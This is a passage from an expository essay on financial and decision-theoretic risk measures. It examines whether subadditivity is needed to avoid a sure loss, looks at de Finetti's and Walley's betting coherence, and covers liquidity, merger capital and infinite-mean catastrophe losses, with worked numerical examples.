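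The next table adds elicitability. A risk measure is elicitable if it is the x that minimizes the expected value of some loss function, so forecasts of it can be scored against actual outcomes.

| Measure | Coherent | Bayes risk measure | Elicitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value at risk | No | No | Yes |
| Expected shortfall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropic measure | No | Yes | Yes |
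| Worst case with C fixed | Yes | No | No |

Embrechts and colleagues prove that, among risk measures that are monotone and translation invariant and give an empty position zero risk, only the entropic measures are both Bayes risk measures and elicitable. These include expected loss as the limiting case θ = 0. For these measures, the x that minimizes expected loss equals the minimum expected loss. Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, so a forecaster who reports it must also report value at risk for the forecast to be scored.

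### Tilted distributions and beliefs

The worst-case method uses two kinds of probability, the posterior and the tilted distributions. McAlinn and Takanashi's distinction between beliefs and decision rules helps distinguish them. A posterior that represents beliefs comes from a joint probability model, which also determines how strongly the data should change it. When an update is based on some other loss, no such model sets its scale, so the analyst must choose, justify and report one. The analyst must do the same for C and θ. McAlinn and Takanashi add that update coherence is a different requirement from dynamic consistency, under which a plan that is best now remains best once the information arrives. Satisfying the first does not guarantee the second.

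The loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is, should be separate from the criterion for comparing uncertain outcomes. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization* makes this separation in the design of communication networks. It uses one function to value the service each user receives and a separate criterion, which may be expected utility or something more cautious, to evaluate the uncertain total. A Bayesian who uses the checks in this section keeps her loss function and posterior and temporarily changes only the criterion.

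Watson and Holmes's footnote example shows why she must change back afterwards. With C = 0.1, the worst distribution for gamble A gives heads a probability of 0.72, and the worst distribution for gamble B gives tails a probability of 0.72. Each distribution is reasonable for assessing its own gamble, but she can't believe both about the same toss, because the probabilities of heads and tails would add up to 1.44.

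## Whether avoiding a sure loss requires subadditivity

A Bayesian can dismiss many complaints about her attitude to risk as matters of taste, but not a proof that her own numbers commit her to losing money whatever happens, because Bayesian coherence in de Finetti's sense forbids this. If subadditivity were the only way to avoid such a loss, she would have to accept the axiom. Watson and Holmes's two gambles are a good test because anyone who takes both is certain to lose £10.

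### The coin example in full

Gamble A loses £10 if a fair coin lands heads, and gamble B loses £10 if the same toss lands tails. Watson and Holmes define ρ(A + B) as the risk of the combined loss, which here is a sure £10. The table shows five risk measures applied to the gambles.

| Measure | ρ(A) | ρ(B) | ρ(A) + ρ(B) | ρ(A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £5 | £5 | £10 | £10 |
| Worst case | £10 | £10 | £20 | £10 |
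| Expected shortfall, q = 0.5 | £10 | £10 | £20 | £10 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.1 per pound | £6.20 | £6.20 | £12.40 | £10 |
| VaR, q = 0.6 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10 |

Subadditivity requires that the last column never exceed the one before it, and only VaR violates this. Any measure that satisfies translation invariance and gives an empty position zero risk must assign the sure loss a risk of £10. If it also gives gambles with the same odds the same risk, then A and B are equally risky, and subadditivity fails only if the risk of each is below £5. The example therefore counts against subadditivity only for someone who rates a gamble as less risky than its expected loss.

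Watson and Holmes do not name the measure they meant. Their remark comes in a passage about VaR, the only measure they call incoherent, so the most charitable reading is that they meant a quantile. On that reading, the example works for any tail probability of at least 0.5 but less than 1. Below 0.5, the VaR of each gamble is £10 and the axiom holds, so the example fails at the 1 or 5 per cent usual in finance.

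Subadditivity holds if "risk" means the probability of losing something, a reading the footnote suggests by stressing that taking both gambles makes the loss certain. That probability is a half for each gamble and one for the pair, so the pair's risk equals the sum of the separate risks. In general, the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

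### From a broken axiom to a certain loss

Suppose a person will take on any loss X from anyone who pays her ρ(X). If ρ is VaR at 0.6, she takes on A and B, each for nothing, and loses £10 however the coin lands. Pelessoni and Vicig (2002) proved in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* that VaR does not always avoid a sure loss.

Lowering the tail probability to 5 per cent does not protect an agent who judges gambles by VaR from a sure loss. Suppose there are twenty gambles on one roll of a fair twenty-sided die, each losing £10 on a different number. Each gamble loses with probability 5 per cent, so its VaR at 5 per cent is zero and she accepts it without compensation. If she accepts all twenty, she is certain to lose £10.

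The die is also a problem for trimmed expected loss, which Watson and Holmes review as a robust alternative to expected loss. This measure discards the highest and lowest losses and averages the rest. Trimming 5 per cent at each end removes the only loss in each gamble, so the average is zero. Their case against subadditivity is stronger with this measure than with the coin, because statisticians often use trimmed averages. But a person who charged the trimmed average would still lose £10 for certain.

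Three of the four coherence axioms are enough to prevent this. Suppose she takes on the losses X₁, …, Xₙ. Let S be their sum and let R be the total she receives, ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ). If she is sure to lose at least some positive amount ε, then S ≥ R + ε in every state, and so:

1. By monotonicity and translation invariance, ρ(S) ≥ ρ(R + ε) = R + ε + ρ(0).
2. By subadditivity, ρ(0) = ρ(0 + 0) ≤ 2ρ(0), so ρ(0) is not negative and ρ(S) ≥ R + ε.
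3. By subadditivity again, ρ(S) ≤ R, which contradicts line 2.

Positive homogeneity plays no part in the proof.

### Safety without subadditivity

Subadditivity is sufficient for avoiding a sure loss but not necessary. Suppose an agent charges ρ(X) to take on each loss X, and there is a single probability distribution P such that ρ(X) is never less than the expected loss E_P[X]. Her total receipts are then at least the expected value of her total loss under P. A loss cannot exceed its own average in every state, so she cannot be certain to lose.

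The entropic measure with positive θ passes this test, with her own probabilities as P. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of exp(θX) is at least the exponential of the average of θX, and the measure never falls below the expected loss. It breaks subadditivity when a bet doubles, as an earlier section showed. But if she takes on two copies of gamble A for £6.20 each, she might wish she had charged more, yet she does not face a sure loss, because she gains £12.40 on tails and loses £7.60 on heads.

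The converse also holds when there are finitely many states, so every safe measure has such a distribution P. The net gains from her trades form a convex cone, and safety means that no point in the cone is negative in every state. A plane therefore separates the cone from the points that are negative in every state. As in the proof of the representation theorem, the plane's weights give a probability distribution. Under that distribution, no trade she accepts has a negative expected gain, so ρ(X) is at least E_P[X].

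This leads to an exact test of whether VaR at tail probability q avoids a sure loss. If some state has a probability greater than q, VaR is never less than the loss in that state, so the distribution that puts all its weight there serves as P. If no state is that likely, she will accept, for no payment, a separate bet on each state that loses £10 if that state occurs. One of the states must occur, so she is certain to lose £10.

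The two bonds from the earlier section pass the test, because the state in which neither defaults has a probability of 92.16 per cent, which exceeds the tail probability of 5 per cent. In a world that contains only these bonds, nobody can force a sure loss on a person who uses VaR, even though VaR violates subadditivity for the pair. She ignores a 4 per cent chance of losing £100, which is a serious mistake but not an inconsistency in de Finetti's sense. If the losses depend on a quantity with a smooth distribution, however, no single state has positive probability and VaR is unsafe at every q.

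Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions* shows that convex risk measures in general can also avoid sure loss without being subadditive. A convex risk measure avoids sure loss exactly when it does not give an empty position a negative risk. A person whose measure gave it a risk of −£1 would pay £1 to take on nothing. Pelessoni and Vicig recommend setting the risk of an empty position to zero. They consider the resulting measures suitable for risk-averse people because risk can then grow faster than the stake.

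### De Finetti's exact prices and the package principle

De Finetti required more than subadditivity because his decision maker names one price for each loss and trades in either direction at that price. Suppose she prices a sure loss of £10 at £10. If her prices for A and B add up to less than £10, an opponent can pay her those prices to take on both losses, and she loses the difference. If they add up to more than £10, the opponent can have her pay those prices to pass on both losses, and she receives only £10 in return, whichever way the coin lands. So her prices must add up to exactly £10.

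Subadditivity rules out only the first kind of trap. A person who used expected shortfall at 0.5 as both her buying and her selling price would pay £20 for separate bets that together return a certain £10. Risk-measure coherence therefore does not imply Bayesian coherence. If she buys and sells at the same price, the only coherent risk measures that protect her from a sure loss are expected losses under a single probability distribution.

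De Finetti's argument assumes that someone who would accept each of several bets by itself will also accept them all together. In his survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the package principle and states it as the assumption that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick attacked it in 1986 and Patrick Maher in 1993.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes someone who has $2 and needs to get home. The bus costs $1, but she would prefer a cab, which costs $6. She is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and she would accept the same bet on a five. She refuses to make both bets, because if she lost them both she would have to walk. Her choices are not foolish, even though she values the two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values.

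Hájek describes a different kind of interference, in which placing one bet affects the outcome of another. He might be confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes a bet on her mood less attractive.

Without the package principle, a person whose risk measure violates subadditivity can avoid a sure loss by pricing each new loss given what she already holds. She charges ρ(X₁) for the first loss, ρ(X₁ + X₂) − ρ(X₁) for the second, and so on. If an empty position has zero risk, the charges add up to ρ(S), the risk of the total loss S. A sure loss would mean S ≥ ρ(S) + ε in every state for some ε > 0, and monotonicity and translation invariance alone rule that out. Under VaR at 0.6, for example, she takes on A for nothing, then charges £10 for B, and breaks even.

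The same remedy protects a Bayesian who likes risk. If θ is −0.1 per pound, she will take on either gamble alone for £3.80, and taking on both at that price would lose her £2.40 for certain. But once she holds A, she charges £6.20 for B, because B removes her chance of escaping without a loss. Savage's axioms permit her preferences, and she is open to a sure loss only if she prices the two gambles separately and honours both prices.

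Armendt regards the sure loss as a dramatic illustration of a deeper fault, that of valuing one thing in two different ways depending on how it is described. He finds this idea in the work of Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who proposed the betting argument in 1926. Under VaR at 0.6, the coin gambles seem to be worth nothing when described as two bets and £10 when described as one. Armendt acknowledges that a critic such as Schick can answer that the pair has a single value, £10, and that each bet is worth nothing when held alone. These values are inconsistent only if the values of the separate bets must add up to the value of the pair, which is the point in dispute.

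Armendt himself replies that a person who minds two losses together more than twice as much as one should also refuse to bet at the same odds when the stake doubles. De Finetti's theory already assumes constant odds, so in Armendt's view this person rejects the theory's conception of belief but has not found a fallacy in the argument. This fairly describes a risk-averse Bayesian who prices bets in pounds, since a doubled bet is a package of two copies of the original.

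She could restore additivity by stating the stakes in utility instead of pounds. Hájek objects that this makes the betting argument redundant, because theorists usually define utility by a theorem like Savage's, which already supplies the probabilities.

De Finetti stated his argument in money but limited it to modest sums, for which he thought it reasonable to ignore risk aversion. He called this assumption "rigidity in the face of risk". Angelini and Maturo argue that, under this assumption, additivity is an exact property of prices in money, not a convenient approximation. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) describe linear utility as the main restriction of de Finetti's principle and consider it reasonable for small stakes.

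Under the entropic measure, the percentage lost depends heavily on the size of the stake. Suppose that a person with θ = 0.1 per pound both bought and sold at her price for taking on a loss. With £10 gambles she would pay £12.40 for a certain £10, a loss of 24 per cent. With £1 gambles the loss would be about 2.5 per cent, and with 10p gambles about 0.25 per cent. But de Finetti's definition also lets the opponent trade in any amount, so the opponent can choose stakes too large for the approximation to hold. Armendt suggests assuming constant odds only within a suitable range of stakes.

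### Separate prices for buying and selling

The statistician Cedric Smith, in 1961, and later the philosopher Peter Williams allowed a person to name two prices, the most she would pay for a gamble and the least she would sell it for. She need not trade at prices between the two. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, describes this as a simple extension of de Finetti's scheme. Peter Walley developed the idea into a general theory of lower and upper previsions, his names for the buying and selling prices.

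Taking on gamble A is the same as selling a payment of £10 on heads, so her selling price for that payment is ρ(A). Her buying price for it is −ρ(−A), because −A is a gain of £10 on heads.

| Measure | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.1 per pound | £3.80 | £6.20 |
| Expected shortfall, q = 0.6 | £1.67 | £8.33 |
| Worst case | £0 | £10.00 |
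| VaR, q = 0.6 | £10.00 | £0 |

VaR puts her buying price above her selling price, so someone can sell her the payment for £10, buy it back for nothing and keep the £10 without waiting for the toss. Subadditivity prevents this. Since A + (−A) = 0 and ρ(0) is at least zero, it gives 0 ≤ ρ(0) ≤ ρ(A) + ρ(−A), so the buying price cannot be above the selling price.

With separate buying and selling prices, additivity weakens to subadditivity. If she will take on X for ρ(X) and Y for ρ(Y), then she will take on both for ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so her lowest price for the pair is at most that sum. It can be lower because X and Y may offset each other. If she will also trade any positive multiple of X at the same rate, ρ is positively homogeneous.

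Walley's coherence is stricter than avoiding a sure loss, because it also requires each of a person's prices to be consistent with what she has committed to accept at her other prices. The VaR prices for the two bonds avoid a sure loss but are not coherent in his sense. Someone willing to take on each bond for nothing is committed to taking on both for nothing, so she cannot also demand £100 for the pair.

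Pelessoni and Vicig (2002) showed that coherent risk measures are a special case of Walley's upper previsions. Their definition also applies to any collection of losses, whereas the four axioms require a collection that includes all sums and multiples of its members. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) lists coherent risk measures among several theories of uncertainty that Walley's coherence includes. This connection gives the four axioms a justification based on betting that does not depend on banking or regulation.

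This justification still depends on the package principle. Walley infers "she will take on both" from "she will take on each", and the traveller with $2 rejects that step. Pelessoni and Vicig's convex previsions weaken the principle by combining bets only in weighted averages. Someone with convex previsions may accept half of each of two bets without committing herself to both in full. She can therefore charge £6.20 for one copy of a bet and £14.34 for two.

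In 1962, de Finetti and Savage used an example to object to the use of two prices. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) retell it in euros in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. A person may buy any of 100 tickets that each pay €100 if some event occurs, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100. She may also buy any of 100 tickets, at the same prices, that each pay €100 if the event does not occur. If her probability of the event is 0.63, she buys the 63 cheapest tickets of the first kind and the 37 cheapest of the second. She gains €3,581 if the event occurs and €981 if it does not.

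Suppose instead that her probability is only known to lie between 0.53 and 0.73, and that she buys each ticket that is worth its price even at the less favourable end of that range. She then buys 53 tickets on the event and 27 against it, and gains €3,491 if the event happens and €891 if it doesn't. Either way, she gains €90 less than she would with a probability of exactly 0.63.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that the buyer must judge the tickets one at a time. A €60 ticket on the event and a €30 ticket against it both look too expensive separately, but together they cost €90 and pay a certain €100. If she judges whole bundles by their lowest expected gain, she buys 53 tickets on the event and 47 against it, and no remaining pair would give her a sure profit. Her measure is subadditive, so it reflects the hedge between the two tickets, but only when she applies it to both together.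 Pricing the parts of a package separately may lead someone with a subadditive measure to miss a good package, or someone whose measure violates subadditivity to accept a bad one.

De Finetti also thought that a gap between two prices merely showed that someone had not finished working out her opinion. He and Savage compared such an opinion to the area of a triangle when one knows only its longest and shortest sides. The area has a definite value, but one knows only that it lies between two limits. This may explain a gap that comes from vague probabilities, but not the gap between £3.80 and £6.20 in the table, where the probability of heads is exactly one half and the gap comes from risk aversion.

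Under Walley's two prices, unlike de Finetti's single price, the prices of simple bets on events do not determine the prices of all other gambles. Suppose three horses run a race, and consider two coherent measures. The first takes the highest expected loss over all distributions that give no horse more than a 0.6 chance. The second takes the highest over only (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both give a price of £6 for a loss of £10 if a particular horse wins, and £10 for a loss of £10 if either of two particular horses wins. But for a loss of £10 if the first horse wins and £20 if the second wins, the first measure gives £16 and the second £14. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) use the prices of simple bets, which they call upper probabilities, to sort all coherent risk measures into layers.

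### Is a bet a decision?

*Betting, Bookies and Bayes* (2012), a blog post, quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who finds sure-loss arguments unappealing because "a bet is a game not a decision". A bet needs a second player who offers it. If nobody exploits a person's inconsistent prices, they may never cost her anything. Hájek similarly argues that even someone who meets a cunning bookmaker can refuse to bet.

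The objection is weak when applied to an insurer or an exchange, which quotes prices to strangers who choose what to trade. An insurer that priced each policy by its VaR at 5 per cent could well attract the customers with the twenty-sided die. The objection is much stronger when an individual chooses a medical treatment or a pension.

In reply, a commenter on the post asked Gelman why the second player could not be Nature. Another answered that Nature does not normally try to turn people into money pumps, and Gelman wrote that he had bet against people but never against Nature. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom the blog post *Bayesians Say the Cutest Things* quotes with some amusement, argue that every action, including doing nothing, is a kind of bet. This answers the point about refusing to bet, but it does not show that a person will ever face the particular combination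 of choices that makes her lose for certain.

A better reply uses de Finetti's equivalent definition by penalties, described in the first section, which has no bookmaker. If a person states £6.20 as her estimate of the loss from A and also from B, her squared errors add up to about 52.9 whichever way the coin lands. If she had stated £5 for each, the total would have been 50. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives conditions under which other penalties can replace the squared error for events.

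However, this argument does not work as a defence of subadditivity, because it also rules out every coherent measure that is not an expected loss. The worst-case measure, for example, assigns £10 to each gamble and has a total penalty of 100. The penalty argument applies to a person who is estimating a loss. A price for taking on a loss is not an estimate of it, so there is no reason for the price to minimise her error.

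Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, considers scientists who say that they do not bet. Many of them test every hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, whatever the sample size. In 2002, Schervish and his co-authors showed how to translate this habit into gambles that together produce a sure loss. Malinsky replies that the stakes in those gambles correspond to nothing a scientist does in a laboratory. But he adds that the habit also conflicts with a scientist's own preference for lower error rates, once she applies that preference to several tests together.

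Suppose she runs two experiments, one with a single measurement and one with ten, to find out whether a quantity is 0 or 1. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If she tests both at 5 per cent, she can expect 0.10 false alarms in total if the true value is 0, and 0.81 missed effects if it is 1. If she tests the small experiment at 7 per cent and the large one at 3 per cent, she can still expect 0.10 false alarms but only 0.78 missed effects. She does worse with the 5 per cent tests, even with no opponent involved, because she chose the two levels separately instead of together.

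## Whether real combinations of risks break the axiom

Avoiding a sure loss does not require subadditivity, but the axiom might still describe correctly how risks combine. Watson and Holmes wrote that it fails in many applications, yet their only example was the pair of bets on one coin toss. Writers on finance and insurance have described more realistic cases involving shares that are hard to sell, banks that merge, and catastrophes with enormous losses. In all of these cases, a combination can be worse than its parts suggest, but for different reasons, some of which do not count against the axiom.

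### Actions whose losses do not add up

Suppose a person has to sell shares with a market price of £10, and each 1,000 shares she sells lowers the average price she receives by £1. If she sells 1,000 shares, she receives £9,000, which is £1,000 less than their market value. If she sells 2,000, she receives £16,000 and loses £4,000, four times as much.

Medicines can interact in a similar way. Suppose there are 100 equally likely types of patient. Drug A alone harms one type, drug B alone harms another, and the two drugs together harm those two types and four more. Each harmed patient spends 10 days in hospital. The expected loss is 0.1 days for each drug alone and 0.6 days for both together, three times the sum of the separate losses.

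Neither example violates subadditivity. In the axiom, X + Y is the arithmetic sum of two losses in each state. For the drugs, this sum is 10 days for the two types of patient whom a single drug would harm, so its expected value is 0.2 days, the same as the total for the separate drugs. A patient who takes both drugs faces a different loss, that of the action "take both", and no axiom relates the risk of this action to the risks of taking each drug alone. The inequality that fails here also fails for expected loss, which obeys all four axioms, so interactions like these give a Bayesian no reason to prefer expected loss to any other coherent measure.

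Artzner and his co-authors anticipated the problem in a remark after their homogeneity axiom. They accept that a position's size can affect its risk, for instance because a large position takes longer to sell. They argue that the calculation of the position's future value should include these effects, and that the axioms, which apply to the resulting random values, remain reasonable.

Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, formalised this reply. They distinguish the risk of a random value from the risk of a portfolio, which is a list of holdings. A portfolio's value need not be a linear function of its holdings, and it depends on a liquidity policy, a rule about what the owner must be able to do with the portfolio. If the owner of the 2,000 shares must be able to sell them all, her loss is £4,000. If she only needs to raise £9,000 in cash, she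 can sell half of them and lose £1,000, provided the price then recovers.

Acerbi and Scandolo show that a coherent measure of values produces a convex measure of portfolios. In the share example, selling n shares costs 0.001 × n² pounds, a convex function of n, so a weighted average of two portfolios never loses more in any state than the same weighted average of their losses. By monotonicity, the combined portfolio's risk is at most the risk of the averaged losses, which by subadditivity and homogeneity is at most the same weighted average of the two portfolios' risks. The convexity that Föllmer and Schied adopted as an axiom therefore follows from the four axioms and an illiquid market. He, Kou and Peng (2022), in *Risk Measures*, report a similar finding by Weber and co-authors in 2013 for systems in which trades move prices.

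The reply rescues the axiom, but it leaves open what the axiom means for actions that nobody can add or scale. A doctor cannot give half an operation, and a health service cannot adopt two screening schedules at once. She can still choose between treatments by tossing a coin. By subadditivity and homogeneity,

ρ(X/2 + Y/2) ≤ (ρ(X) + ρ(Y))/2,

and X/2 + Y/2 is the average loss for each type of patient if a coin decides between the treatments. For actions like these, the axiom amounts to the preference for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler put into their theory.

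Even this reading treats an even chance of 10 days in hospital as if it were 5 certain days, an assumption that a doctor may reject. At a tail probability of 1 per cent, the expected shortfall of either drug is 10 days. With a coin toss between them, two types of patient each have an average loss of 5 days, so the expected shortfall calculated from these averages is only 5 days. But the patient has a 1 per cent chance of 10 days in hospital with either drug, and the same chance with the coin toss. A doctor who regards the coin toss as one more source of uncertainty therefore sees no benefit in it.

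### Losses that fall on other people

A merger can change who pays for a loss without changing the loss. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, compare the interests of shareholders and regulators. If a firm with capital K suffers a loss X larger than K, its owners end with nothing, and its creditors bear the rest. The owners therefore keep the larger of K − X and zero. For two firms,

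max(K₁ + K₂ − X₁ − X₂, 0) ≤ max(K₁ − X₁, 0) + max(K₂ − X₂, 0),

so the owners never gain from removing the firewall between the firms. In the earlier example of two units with £10 of capital each, one of which lost £15, the owners keep £10 if the units are separate and £5 if they are merged. For the creditors, as that example showed, merging is better.

Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, use this asymmetry to dispute the claim that a merger does not create extra risk. They argue that if Barings Bank had made its Singapore unit a separate institution, the unit's failure in 1995 would not have brought down the whole bank. They also point out that credit rating agencies do not raise a firm's rating because it has merged, and may lower it, as happened after Bank of America merged with Merrill Lynch in 2008.

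A merger can also spread failure to banks that did not take part in it. Suppose banks A and B each have £60 of assets and £50 of debt, and so £10 of capital. Households lent A its £50, and a third bank, C, lent B its £50. C has only £4 of capital. Bank A then loses £30 on its assets.

| | A and B separate | A and B merged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Households lose | £20 | £5 |
| C loses on its loan | £0 | £5 |
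| Owners of A and B lose | £10 | £20 |
| Banks that fail | A | The merged bank and C |

If the banks are separate, A has £30 left to pay debts of £50, and B repays its loan in full. If they have merged, the new bank has £90 to pay debts of £100, so each lender gets back 90 per cent. C loses £5, which is more than its capital, so it fails too. If B had borrowed from insured depositors instead of from C, the merger would have cost the deposit insurer £5.

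After the merger, the creditors of A and B together lose £10 instead of £20, which supports the usual argument for subadditivity. But a regulator who worries about a collapse of the banking system may care more about the number of failures. Dhaene and colleagues accept that merging typically makes a complete breakdown of the system more likely, and consider subadditivity more questionable for that reason. A subadditive capital requirement also rewards firms for merging, and so may help to create banks that are too big to fail, according to He and colleagues.

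None of this contradicts the arithmetic of the axiom, because the total loss is £30 in both columns. But a measure applied to each bank's own losses leaves out the harm to C. A Bayesian regulator would include that harm in her loss function and compare the merged and separate arrangements as two actions, just as a doctor compares giving one drug with giving two.

### Capital after a merger

Dhaene and colleagues make a more precise objection about the capital a firm saves by merging. Suppose two firms each hold one of the two bonds from the earlier section, and a regulator requires capital equal to expected shortfall. Each bond has a 4 per cent chance of losing £100 and an expected shortfall of £80, while the pair has an expected shortfall of £103.20.

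If the firms are separate and one bond defaults, the loss exceeds that firm's capital by £20. If both default, the total shortfall is £40. A merged firm with £103.20 of capital has no shortfall after one default, but has a shortfall of £96.80 after two. So in the worst case, creditors lose more than twice as much after the merger.

A regulator might therefore demand that a merger not increase the gap in any state. Dhaene and colleagues prove that this demand conflicts with subadditivity. If both losses can exceed their separate capital at the same time, the merged firm must hold at least the sum of the separate amounts. With the bonds, the gap after two defaults can stay at £40 only if the merged firm holds £160. A subadditive measure that meets the demand must be exactly additive for every such pair of losses, so it can require less capital after a merger only when the two firms can never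 run short together.

The demand is too strong for most purposes because it doesn't account for how rarely the worst case occurs. Both bonds default with probability 0.16 per cent, so the average gap after the merger is 0.0016 × 96.80, or about £0.155. For the separate firms it is 2 × 0.04 × 20 = £1.60. The merger saves £56.80 of capital and still cuts the average gap by about nine-tenths.

A merger can, however, increase the average loss not covered by capital. Dhaene and colleagues give an example, restated here in pounds. Each of two losses is equally likely to take any value from £0 to £100. When the first loss is above £90, the second equals it. Otherwise the second is equally likely to take any value from £0 to £90, independently of the first. At a tail probability of 15 per cent, expected shortfall is £92.50 for each loss and £180 for the pair, £5 less than the sum. If capital equals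 expected shortfall, the average uncovered loss is £0.56 for the two separate firms combined but £1.00 after the merger. In the worst tenth of cases the losses are equal, so merging provides no protection. But expected shortfall at 15 per cent also covers less severe cases, where the losses can partly offset each other, and this lowers the capital requirement.

Whether the merger is a mistake depends on the cost of capital. Dhaene and colleagues propose that a regulator minimise a total cost, which is the average gap plus ε for every pound of capital. In their example, the merger saves £5 of capital and adds about £0.44 to the average gap, so it raises the total cost if ε is below about 0.09 and lowers it if ε is higher. The total cost is ε times the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise, so the best amount of capital is again VaR, at tail probability ε, and the lowest total cost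 is ε times the expected shortfall. The next table applies this rule to the two bonds, with ε = 0.05.

| | Capital | Average gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, separate firms | £0 | £8.00 | £8.00 |
| VaR, merged firm | £100 | £0.16 | £5.16 |
| Expected shortfall, separate firms | £160 | £1.60 | £9.60 |
| Expected shortfall, merged firm | £103.20 | £0.155 | £5.31 |

Under VaR, the merger raises the capital requirement from nothing to £100, which looks like the familiar failure of subadditivity, but the regulator's total cost falls from £8 to £5.16. When capital is set by VaR at ε, a merger never raises this total cost, because the minimised cost is proportional to expected shortfall and therefore subadditive.

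Dhaene and colleagues stress that VaR in this problem is the action a regulator who minimises expected loss would choose, not a measure of risk. Decision theory does not require the best action for a combined problem to be smaller than the sum of the best actions for its parts. A VaR figure that breaks subadditivity may therefore reflect the best reserve rather than how bad the combined position is.

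### Losses with an infinite average

Some risks are worse together at every level of probability. The simplest example uses the Lévy distribution, which describes 1 divided by the square of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is usually moderate, but it is huge when the normal number is close to zero. Huge losses are frequent enough to make the mean infinite, so the average of a sample rises without limit as the sample grows.

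Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe the family of stable distributions to which it belongs. The sum of independent losses from one of these distributions has the same distribution as a single loss, apart from its scale and location. For the Lévy distribution, the sum of two has the distribution of four times one. Every quantile of the pair is therefore twice the sum of the separate quantiles:

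| Tail probability | VaR of one loss | Sum of two VaRs | VaR of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.20 | 4.40 | 8.79 |
| 5 per cent | 254 | 509 | 1,017 |
| 1 per cent | 6,366 | 12,732 | 25,463 |

A coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses cannot be finite here. By homogeneity, the pair's risk is 4ρ(X), and by subadditivity it is at most 2ρ(X). Since X is never negative, ρ(X) must be either zero or infinite. It cannot be zero, because X is at least as risky as losing £2.20 on the toss of a coin. If that bet had zero risk, so would a bet on heads and a bet on tails together, since the two have the same distribution, yet together they lose £2.20 for certain. So ρ(X) is infinite, and subadditivity holds only trivially, because both sides are infinite. Expected loss is also infinite, so a Bayesian who measures losses in pounds has the same problem. A coherent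 measure can stay finite only if it replaces her probabilities with others that make huge losses rarer.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a similar result for Pareto distributions, which insurers use to model catastrophes. If the scale is £1, a Pareto loss exceeds x pounds with probability x^(−α) for any x above 1. A lower tail index α means a heavier tail, and the mean loss is infinite if α is 1 or less. The paper shows that in that case a weighted average of independent losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum, so VaR breaks subadditivity at every tail probability.

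When α = 1, one loss exceeds £10 with probability 10 per cent. If a person instead takes half of each of two losses, the probability of losing more than £10 rises to 11.5 per cent. Each loss is at least £1, so the average of the two exceeds £10 whenever one of them exceeds £19. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2 per cent. The rest comes from cases in which two moderately large losses coincide. Sharing halves the effect of each catastrophe but nearly doubles the number that can do damage, and with tails this heavy the second effect is stronger.

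Chen and colleagues also prove that sharing can't raise VaR at every tail probability when the average loss is finite. When X and Y have the same distribution, half of X plus half of Y has the same average as X alone. If every quantile of the shared position were at least as large as that of X and some were larger, its average would be larger too. So with finite averages, if sharing raises VaR at one tail probability, it must lower VaR at another.

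*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) suggests a way to understand why diversification can be harmful when the average loss is infinite. It observes that diversification normally pulls a position towards its average, and a person who bears losses wants to avoid being close to an infinite average. On this view, diversification has the same effect as always, but the usual belief that deviation from the average is risky no longer holds.

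Losses like these occur in practice. According to Chen and Wang, researchers have estimated tail indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada. A study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and error, found indices below 1 in six of eight business lines, though significantly so in only two. Returns on ordinary financial assets, however, usually have a finite average.

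Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, even though the world has only a finite amount of money, because these models often fit the data better and cutting off the tail at an arbitrary point can give misleading results. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the total loss or to the separate losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that the ordering still holds after any increasing transformation of the total loss, but may not hold if the separate losses are transformed.

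Suppose a person can lose at most £100, because that is all she has, and the rest of any larger loss falls on someone else, as with a firm that has limited liability. With a tail index of 1, a single loss costs her £5.61 on average, and taking half of each of two losses costs her £6.27. She is better off not sharing, though all her losses are now finite. Suppose instead that each loss is itself at most £100, because it comes from damage to a building worth £100. Both arrangements then cost £5.61 on average, and sharing reduces the spread, so a risk-averse person prefers it.

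This is the strongest real support for Watson and Holmes's remark. A Bayesian whose disutility levels off once she is ruined can evaluate these risks and will rank a concentrated position above a diversified one. Her beliefs are consistent, and she has no unusual taste for gambling at ordinary stakes. But a risk-averse Bayesian whose disutility has no upper limit gets an infinite expected loss from both positions, as Chen and colleagues point out, so she cannot choose between them by comparing expected losses. Chen and Wang suggest that she compare the two losses quantile by quantile and add up the differences in disutility, in which case she too prefers not to diversify.

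### How often value at risk breaks the axiom

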